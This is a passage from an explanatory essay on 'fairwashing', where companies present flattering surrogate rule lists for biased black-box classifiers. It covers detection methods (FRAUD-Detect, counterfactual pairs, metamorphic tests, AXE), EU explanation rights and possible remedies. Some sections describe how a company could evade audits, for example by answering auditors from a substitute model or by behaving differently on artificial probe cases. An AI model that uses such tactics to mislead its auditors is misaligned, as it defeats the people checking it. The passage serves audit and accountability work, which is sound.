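List A forbids 60 of the 140 outsider breaches that the classifier permits, and makes no errors about insiders. Its divergence of 0.56 is well above 0.2, the highest threshold that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tried, so the test catches it. List C passes at any threshold because it has no errors to compare. FRAUD-Detect can therefore detect fairwashing that hides a gap by disagreeing with the model more in one group than in the other, but not fairwashing that reproduces every verdict and gives a false reason for it. The surrogate that attributed a bank's refusals to short credit histories instead of foreign birth would also pass.

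The test also flags list B, which makes the classifier look worse than it is. It measures only whether the errors are uneven, so it can't show whether they make the classifier look better or worse.

The divergence becomes infinite whenever a rate is zero in group 1 and above zero in group 0, and a single case can cause this. Suppose a surrogate matches the classifier on 999 of the 1,000 promises and wrongly forbids one breach against an outsider. Its divergence is 0.007 from insiders to outsiders but infinite from outsiders to insiders. An auditor can avoid this by adding a small amount to each count before computing the rates.

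She also has to require a minimum fidelity. The surrogate "refuse everyone" has $T = F = 0$ in both groups, so its divergence and gap are both zero. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the surrogate's gap is $(T-F)$ times the model's, so it can be zero for an unfair model only if $T = F$. Such a surrogate is uninformative, because it approves the people the model approves and the people the model refuses at the same rate. She can detect it by comparing its fidelity with that of a constant surrogate.

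### How well the test worked

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on the COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing data. They fitted decision-tree and logistic-regression surrogates to four kinds of black-box model while lowering the maximum gap allowed, and the divergence rose as the gap fell. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence.

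The averages over ten random splits are less impressive. The table gives them for the same pairing of random forest and decision tree, at 5% and 50% fairwashing, which presumably means the share of the gap that the surrogate hides.

| Dataset | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.149 ± 0.040 | 0.227 ± 0.095 |
| Adult Income | 0.154 ± 0.017 | 0.170 ± 0.024 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.048 ± 0.013 | 0.054 ± 0.014 |

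On COMPAS, the divergence rises by about half here rather than fourfold, perhaps because the two comparisons start from different trees. On the other two datasets, the increase is smaller than the spread between splits, so an auditor who saw only one surrogate could hardly tell whether it was fairwashed or honest.

No single threshold suits all three datasets either. At 0.1, the test would flag the average surrogate on COMPAS and Adult even at 5% fairwashing, for all four kinds of model, but on Bank Marketing it would miss the average surrogate even at 50%. The threshold is supposed to lie just above the divergence that ordinary imperfect imitation produces, and the auditor has to find that divergence anew for each audit. She could, for example, use the data she already has to fit many honest surrogates to the same verdicts and see how much their divergences vary.

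Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also asked how much a company that knows about the test could still hide. They added the test to the range-of-gaps measure described earlier, computing the range of gaps that faithful logistic regressions can have while still passing at a given threshold. For example, an AdaBoost model trained on COMPAS had a gap of 0.214. A surrogate with no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.1 the lowest gap that passed was 0.107.

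They conclude that the test is robust, because passing it requires showing a larger gap. This is true at the lower threshold, although a company could still hide half of the model's gap, as much as the 2019 experiment set out to hide. Logistic regressions that explained AdaBoost on COMPAS had an average divergence of 0.101 at 5% fairwashing, so the lower threshold of 0.1 would probably also flag about half of the surrogates that hide almost nothing. On Adult, the search didn't reach the smallest possible gap, so the results there may make the test look more robust than it is.

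### Honest surrogates with uneven errors

The test works best if honest surrogates imitate the model equally well in both groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* shows that they often don't. Its surrogates were fitted only for fidelity, yet the share of cases on which a global surrogate matched the model differed between groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The largest differences were on data about law students from five racial groups. Fitting decision trees to equal numbers of cases from each group did not reliably remove the differences, and using fewer features sometimes widened them. An honest developer who keeps the explanation short may therefore increase the risk of a false alarm.

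The same paper proves an identity using signed errors, which are +1 for each person the surrogate wrongly approves, −1 for each person it wrongly refuses and 0 for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' average signed errors equals the difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's, if both gaps keep their sign. For list A, the average is 0 among insiders and −60/200 = −0.30 among outsiders, which matches the 0.30 by which the list understates the gap.

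The honest global surrogates misstated the gap between the groups by 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points, measured as the difference between the groups' signed errors. On Adult, decision trees that explained a neural network misstated the gap by about half a point, while the rule list that LaundryML found understated its forest's gap by 7.2 points. The models and surrogates were of different kinds, but the contrast suggests that a large misstatement on Adult deserves an explanation.

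Signed errors also show which group a surrogate treats more favorably than the model does, while the divergence and the fidelity in each group do not. In an invented example, a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.20, and two surrogates make opposite errors.

| | Overstating surrogate | Understating surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| T and F, men | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.85 and 0.05 |
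| T and F, women | 0.85 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.15 |
| Fidelity, men | 91% | 89% |
| Fidelity, women | 91% | 89% |
| Surrogate's gap | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both surrogates have the same fidelity for men as for women, so a check of fidelity by group would find nothing wrong with either. FRAUD-Detect gives them the same score and flags both at a threshold of 0.1, although only the second hides anything. The first could easily come from an honest fit. For example, a short rule based on income might approve too many borderline men and refuse too many borderline women because the men in the data earn more.

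A flag is therefore a reason to look further, and the next step is to compare the surrogate's gap with the model's. Hinns and colleagues similarly write that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable if the surrogate is imperfect.

### Measuring the model's gap directly

An auditor who can run FRAUD-Detect may not need it. The test requires the model's verdict and the group label for every case in the audit set, and she can calculate the model's gap from these alone. For the promise-breaking classifier, she gets 0.30, whatever list A shows.

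The difference between the two gaps can't show whether the company hid anything on purpose, so an auditor asking whether the company behaved honestly has a fair reason to want another test. But the auditor can tell from the bank's decisions whether it treats women worse, whatever the company intended.

A surrogate can also offer a reason for the gap. A gap of 0.20 between men's and women's approval rates might come from the applicant's sex or from her income. The two explanations call for different remedies and predict different decisions for a woman with a high income. The auditor can't tell which is right from the approval rates alone, and FRAUD-Detect doesn't check the surrogate's stated reasons either. Subtracting the surrogate's gap from the model's is enough to show that the surrogate understates it, but the test can completely miss a false reason for the gap.

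Direct measurement can also mislead, because the result depends on which cases the auditor counts. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a curated sample looked fair even though it stayed close to the biased data it came from. An auditor who lets the company choose the cases may therefore measure a gap of zero for an unfair model.

Complainants' own data avoid this problem, but if everyone in the audit set complained about a refusal, the model's approval rate is zero for both groups, and so is the gap between them. FRAUD-Detect fails on the same data because the true-positive rate is undefined without any approvals. Both methods need data from people the model approved, who have little reason to complain.

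The shortcut is even weaker for moral judgement. Applicants come to a bank with their own incomes and debts, but the auditor of a moral classifier usually has to write the cases, and her choices can change the gap even when the classifier's treatment of outsiders stays the same. Suppose the promise-breaking classifier excuses breaking an informal promise only if it was made to an outsider. In the original audit set, 60 of the 120 outsider cases without averted harm involved such a promise. If only 12 had, the classifier would have permitted 92 of the 200 outsider breaches, and the gap would have been 0.06 instead of 0.30. If every breach in the set had averted serious harm, the gap would have been zero.

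A good judge would also show some gaps. A moral classifier that permits reading a six-year-old's messages more often than an adult's has a gap between age groups, and few people would want to remove it. A gap between insiders and outsiders looks suspicious because being an outsider seems irrelevant to whether a promise binds, and deciding which reasons are relevant is already a moral judgement. Lenders and regulators have to make such judgements too, but they can often start from a law that lists the features a lender may not use, and no such list exists for most moral questions.

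The auditor can remove the influence of her choice of cases by writing them in pairs that differ only in who received the promise. She then measures how often the two verdicts in a pair differ.

### Changing one fact at a time

This comparison tests the surrogate if she runs both the model and the surrogate on each pair. She records both verdicts on a case, changes one feature and records both again. If the model's verdict changes and the surrogate's does not, the surrogate has left out something the model depends on in that case.

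List C, which doesn't mention outsiders, fails this test in all 60 disputed cases. The table shows what happens if the auditor changes all 200 outsiders to insiders and nothing else. The list in the last row states the classifier's full rule, including its exception for informal promises to outsiders.

| | Gap | D | Verdicts that change, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.30 | – | 60 |
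| List A | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| List B | 0.60 | infinite | 120 |
| List C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| List with the full rule | 0.30 | 0 | 60 |

Neither the gap nor the divergence separates list C from the list with the full rule. The changed cases do.

The auditor should count how often each verdict changes rather than measure fidelity again on the new cases. If she switched the promisee's group in all 1,000 cases, C would still match the classifier on 94% of them. Turning the promisee into an outsider in the 800 insider cases changes neither C's verdict nor the classifier's, because none of those cases combines an informal promise with a breach that averts no harm. These easy cases would hide C's failure by keeping its fidelity high, as they do in the original audit set.

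She needs only a few pairs if she draws them from the outsiders. The classifier's verdict changes for 30% of outsiders, so the chance that ten chosen at random include no such case is about 3%. In the whole audit set, only 6% of cases would reveal the problem, so she would need nearly sixty for a similar chance.

The test also has requirements that FRAUD-Detect doesn't. The auditor has to query the model on cases of her own, and the company has to answer with the model it really uses. She also has to think of the feature to change, such as dialect in the earlier example. If a lender's model isn't given an applicant's sex but uses a proxy for it, changing the recorded sex won't change the model's output, however large the gap is. She would have to change the proxy or measure the gap.

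Software engineers use a general version of this method, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output nobody knows. They check whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb applied it to explanations, though not to surrogates of a whole model. They tested LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, on models that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. For each dataset, they trained 85 models and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. The table shows how often the explanations broke each of five rules.

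| What should happen | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each depends more on its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
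| Changing an "irrelevant" feature has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

List C breaks the fourth rule, because being an outsider affects the classifier's output but not the list's. Even with no attempt to mislead, between 26% and 33% of the features that LIME and SHAP rated as irrelevant still noticeably shifted the prediction or its explanation. An auditor who applied the same rule to surrogates should therefore expect honest ones to break it too, and would again need to know how often they do.

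The third rule applied only when two models had different top features. This happened in 10–12% of comparisons with SHAP, and with LIME in 3% for houses and almost none for wines. When the top features differed, the models' behaviour usually didn't match the difference. Spieker and colleagues infer that such disagreements often come from the explanation method rather than the models. They used only 50 test cases per dataset, and they caution that a broken rule doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. For example, features can act in combination, so one with a low score may still matter for some predictions.

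### Real cases or changed ones?

Spieker and colleagues also warn that changing one feature can create a case unlike anything in the data. A loan applicant aged 19 with thirty years of work experience can't exist, so a model's decision about him is weak evidence of how it treats real people. A dishonest company can exploit this by using a model that discriminates when it judges real people but behaves differently on the artificial cases that explanation methods generate.

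*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests its scoring method, AXE, on models of this kind. AXE uses only real cases. For a given case, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the other cases most similar on those features. It then scores the explanation by how well the model's outputs for those similar cases predict its output for the original case.

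Like the metamorphic tests, AXE evaluates feature scores that explain single decisions, not surrogates. The Rashomon set in the paper's title consists of black-box models that make similar predictions, rather than surrogates for one model. Rawal and colleagues built ten models from credit, recidivism and crime data. Each used only race or gender to decide but could make LIME or SHAP name a harmless feature instead. In all ten cases, AXE scored the explanation that named race or gender above those that named harmless features. Two older measures, based on how far the prediction moves when features are changed, were wrong in three and seven of the ten cases.

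This is good evidence that changed inputs can mislead an auditor if the company has prepared for them. But the ten models were an easy test for AXE, because race or gender determined nearly every verdict. On COMPAS, for instance, explanations that named race scored between 0.956 and 0.992, and those that named a harmless feature scored at most 0.761.

This approach would fail if an innocuous feature predicted the verdicts better than the real reason did. In the promise-breaking audit set, harm and informality together predict every verdict, while harm and group membership predict about 94%. AXE would therefore score an explanation based on list C's features above one that named harm and the promisee's outsider status. It can't avoid this error because the audit set contains none of the cases on which C and the classifier disagree.

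Rawal and colleagues exclude changed cases because they believe an explanation of how a model treats real cases shouldn't depend on how it behaves elsewhere. That is reasonable for impossible cases like the 19-year-old with thirty years of experience. But people often break informal promises to members of their own community when no harm is at stake, and the audit set just happens to lack an example. A sensible auditor would include changed cases, but only those that could really occur. A company would also find it harder to give these cases special treatment, because they look like ordinary ones.

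### Looking for the selection itself

An auditor can also check whether the company chose its explanation from several candidates. Hinns and colleagues studied this for counterfactual explanations and, like AXE, focused on single decisions. In their experiments, a provider explained a random forest's predictions on the Adult data and secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor received the provider's code and a stated rule for ranking the candidates, and tried to find out whether the provider had followed the rule.

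Whether the auditor could catch the provider depended on the rule he claimed to follow. If he claimed to give the explanation closest to the person's actual situation, the auditor could rerun the code on ten cases and see that some explanations weren't the closest available. If he claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases, because other explanations often changed equally few features. The auditor could detect the deception in eight of 100 cases. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss it about 43% of the time, and would need to check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding it.

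Cherry-picking was harder to detect when the auditor didn't know the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided those features changed fewer features on average, so its explanations looked better by the stated standard. Changing the seed often affected the quality scores more than the cherry-picking did. An auditor who sees only the explanations, without the code or the model, has almost no chance of detecting the cherry-picking.

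In one respect, an auditor has less evidence of this kind of selection with surrogates than with counterfactuals. A provider of counterfactuals gives each person a separate explanation, any of which can expose the provider, while a developer who fits a surrogate to the whole audit set may submit only one rule list. If the developer shares the code and settings, the auditor can check that they produce that list. But Hinns and colleagues point out that reproducing a reported run can't show how many other runs the provider tried and left out.

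## Who chooses the surrogate and what must be disclosed

If an auditor can't see the rule lists a company rejected, it matters who chose the one presented and what requirements governed the choice. Often the company under audit chooses alone. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation "adversarial" if the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests. A firm that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, so it gains little from misleading them. But a bank that refuses a loan has an interest in giving an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the decision.

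People are often honest with each other because they will meet again and need each other's trust. A bank has less of this incentive with a refused applicant, who may get one explanation and never deal with the bank again. A public scandal would hurt the bank, but its thousands of other customers would have to compare their explanations to find anything wrong. The bank may also want an accurate account of its model for its own lawyers, but it can fit one surrogate for them and a more flattering one for the auditor.

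Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of single decisions, but each choice they say a company can exploit has an equivalent for rule lists.

| The company chooses | What Bordt and colleagues report | Equivalent for rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different weights to the features for the same person and model | The search algorithm and type of surrogate |
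| The method's settings | Counterfactuals depend on what counts as "close", and each person in a German credit dataset had over 100 | The penalty for each rule and the features the rules may mention |
| The model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when the predictions matched | Which of several accurate models to deploy |
| The comparison data | In a constructed example, a different comparison group moved nearly all the weight from one feature to another | The audit set |

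The last two choices remain open even if a regulator prescribes the method and its settings. An examiner might find a deliberate attack on an explanation method by reading the company's code, but Bordt and colleagues see no clear way to object to the choice of one accurate model over another.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws give people a claim to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. They can also contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

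In 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, summarises the case. An algorithm had judged a woman financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, citing trade secrecy as one reason. The court ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes this would reveal a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

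The second law is the AI Act, whose Article 86 covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Since the GDPR rules concern fully automated decisions, Article 86 probably matters most when an employee makes the final decision based on a model's recommendation.

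It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, which reproduces the Act as it stood before this year's amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the article and its date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems covered by Article 86, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The right therefore formally exists already, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply, so it is an open question whether anyone can enforce it in the meantime.

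Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would exempt a loan model that a bank introduces in 2026 and never substantially changes, and the bank's customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

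Neither law specifies how to choose among explanations that match a model's decisions equally well. The court's words "actually applied" seem to exclude list C, which gives a false reason for the promise-breaking classifier's verdicts. But the ruling provides no test for whether a stated reason is false, and someone who sees only her own verdict can't run one. The loophole that Aïvodji and colleagues described in 2019 is therefore narrower but still open. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on Article 86 and warns that without them the right could become a formality, but none of its four main recommendations deals with rival explanations.

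The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers. The Office can appoint outside auditors, order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and fine companies that give misleading answers to its requests. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. They could reach a moral classifier sold by a large AI developer, whereas the two individual rights apply only if somebody uses the classifier's output to make a decision about a person. But a developer who submitted list A with its correct fidelity of 94% could still argue that he had told the Office nothing false.

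### Four remedies

Since the law leaves the choice open, regulators and auditors would have to constrain it in some other way. The table compares four options.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor fits the surrogate | The model's real decisions and the features behind them | The company picking a flattering list | The company supplies false decisions, or the auditor prefers a tidy story |
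| Both sides agree on the method in advance | Written rules on cases, features, penalties and ties | Anyone changing the method after seeing the lists | The agreed method returns a misleading list |
| The company reports the range of faithful lists | A search of the whole Rashomon set | The company presenting one list as the only explanation | The real reason is not in any of the lists |
| A readable model makes the decisions | The company's cooperation and meaningful features | Any difference between the rules shown and the rules used | Readable rules do the job too badly |

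### The auditor fits the surrogate

An auditor who fits her own surrogates needs the model's real decisions. If she gets them by querying the model, the company controls what she sees. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with no other source can't detect when the company answers from a substitute model that passes her fairness test, no matter how many queries she sends.

They propose comparing the answers with decisions from a source the company can't manipulate, such as what ordinary users see. In an experiment on the Adult data, 127 such comparisons, out of 750 queries, gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The two sources didn't match perfectly because the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names, which worked 94.2% of the time. At that rate, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches even if the company were honest. The auditor therefore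 has to know the error rate of her own method, and she can't rely on the company to estimate it, because the company could set the estimate high enough to make its manipulation look like noise.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model doesn't need explanations, because she can test its decisions for discrimination directly. This is a good reason to ignore the company's explanations, but a surrogate she fits herself can suggest what to test. List B has errors, but unlike List A, it would prompt her to change some outsiders to insiders and check whether the model's decisions change.

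The auditor may still prefer A because it is tidier, so letting her fit the surrogate only moves the choice from the company to her. She has less reason than the company to choose badly, unless the company is paying her. One safeguard would be to have two auditors work separately. If one submitted A and the other B, anyone comparing them would see that the model's verdicts don't determine which surrogate to choose.

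### Agreeing on the method in advance

Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before they run it, so that they can't pick the most favourable result afterwards. An auditor and a company could likewise agree in advance on how to choose a surrogate. They would have to settle the audit set, the features the surrogate's rules may use, the maximum length, the minimum fidelity, the random seed and how to break ties. The agreement would bind both of them, so it would also protect against an auditor who favours surrogates that express tidy principles.

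But a method that nobody can manipulate may still give a misleading result. Suppose the parties agree to use the most faithful list that mentions only harm and group membership, and to break ties in favour of the list with fewer conditions. List A then beats list B on the tie-break, and the auditor receives a list that shows no gap between insiders and outsiders. It would be better to agree to disclose every tied list.

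A company that knows the method can train several equally accurate models, apply the method to each, and deploy the one with the most flattering explanation. To prevent this, the company should have to deposit its model with the regulator before it learns the method and the cases, and again after every major update.

With a moral classifier, whoever marks the described acts for features such as harm should not see the classifier's verdicts first. Otherwise the markings can bring back the freedom the agreement was supposed to remove.

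### Reporting the range, or only what the lists share

A company could report how much the faithful lists differ instead of choosing one. An auditor who saw a range as wide as the promise-breaking classifier's, from 0 to at least 0.60, would have reason not to rely on any single list to explain the model's decisions.

Reporting only what the lists have in common can do harm, even though it sounds more cautious. Lists A, B and C all excuse a breach that averts serious harm, and they share nothing else. A report limited to this would read exactly like list A, the most flattering of the three.

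The company should therefore also disclose the cases on which the lists conflict, because seeing where they disagree is more useful to an auditor than any one list. Here, the lists conflict on the 120 outsider cases without averted harm. An auditor who looked at these cases would find that the classifier permits half of the breaches and would almost certainly ask why.

A company can still narrow the range by restricting which lists count. If it allows rules about harm and informality but not about outsiders, and requires perfect fidelity, only C and its equivalents remain. The range shrinks to a single gap of 0.30, and the auditor might take the agreement among these lists as confirmation of a false reason, so she should set the tolerance and the permitted features herself.

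The company also needs to know who belongs to which group, which can be sensitive information. The Omnibus lets companies process data on characteristics such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect certain biases, subject to safeguards. For most systems, this is optional. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the new provision explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

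### Using a readable model in the first place

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and that any other explanation would sometimes be wrong.

If a model is readable, people can see the rules it actually uses. If the owner of the promise-breaking classifier replaced it with list C, informality really would be the reason for the 60 disputed verdicts, and insiders who broke informal promises would benefit from the same rule. The people affected could also check whether the rules are followed. An applicant can work out what decision a published rule list gives in her case, and one contrary decision proves that the lender isn't following it. A lender that publishes a surrogate with 94%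 fidelity can dismiss the same discrepancy as one of the 6% of cases in which the surrogate and the model disagree.

Readable rules can still be unfair, for instance by relying on a proxy feature. They can also hide a black box. "Refuse if the risk score is above 600" is easy to read, but it explains little if another company calculates the score in secret. A readable model also needs the company's cooperation, whereas an auditor can fit a surrogate to an unwilling company's decisions.

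The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes. A company that offers a surrogate as an explanation is in a weak position to say this. If the surrogate $c$ replaced the model $b$, it could lose accuracy only where the two disagree, so

$$\text{accuracy}(c) \;\ge\; \text{accuracy}(b) - \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(c)\big)$$

If a model is right 85% of the time and its surrogate has a fidelity of 98%, the surrogate is right at least 83% of the time. The company can't claim both that the surrogate describes the model very well and that using it in place of the model would lower accuracy by ten points.

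A difference of two percentage points in accuracy can still matter a lot. Suppose a bank's model flags 1% of payments as fraud. The rule "flag nothing" has a fidelity of 99% and would be at most one percentage point less accurate than the model, but it would catch no fraud. The company's objection is therefore strongest when the cases that matter most are rare.

How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the task. Rudin thinks the loss is often negligible for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications and criminal records. The recidivism results fit this fairly well. One of the short lists that Mata, Kanamori and Arimura found was only about three percentage points less accurate than the random forest in the 2019 fairwashing experiment, although the two studies used different samples. The loss was larger in Eshbaugh's study of medical insurance,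 where an ordinary linear regression explained nine points less of the variation than a neural network. Neither comparison was designed to find the best readable model, so the true loss could be smaller in both cases.

Text is much harder to classify with readable rules. The word-based rules that Gao and colleagues tested agreed with a language model on only about three quarters of its decisions, so such rules are unlikely to be a good substitute for a moral classifier that reads whole paragraphs. Someone could mark the relevant features by hand and apply readable rules to those, but they would then make most of the moral judgements while marking the features.

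Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. A company could, for example, search through many equally accurate rule lists for the one that suits it best, though that choice would at least be visible in its decisions. They conclude that anyone who deploys a black box has considerable discretion, which neither explanations nor regulation can completely remove. They write that if a society is unwilling to allow any such discretion in some kind of decision, it has to forbid black-box models for it.
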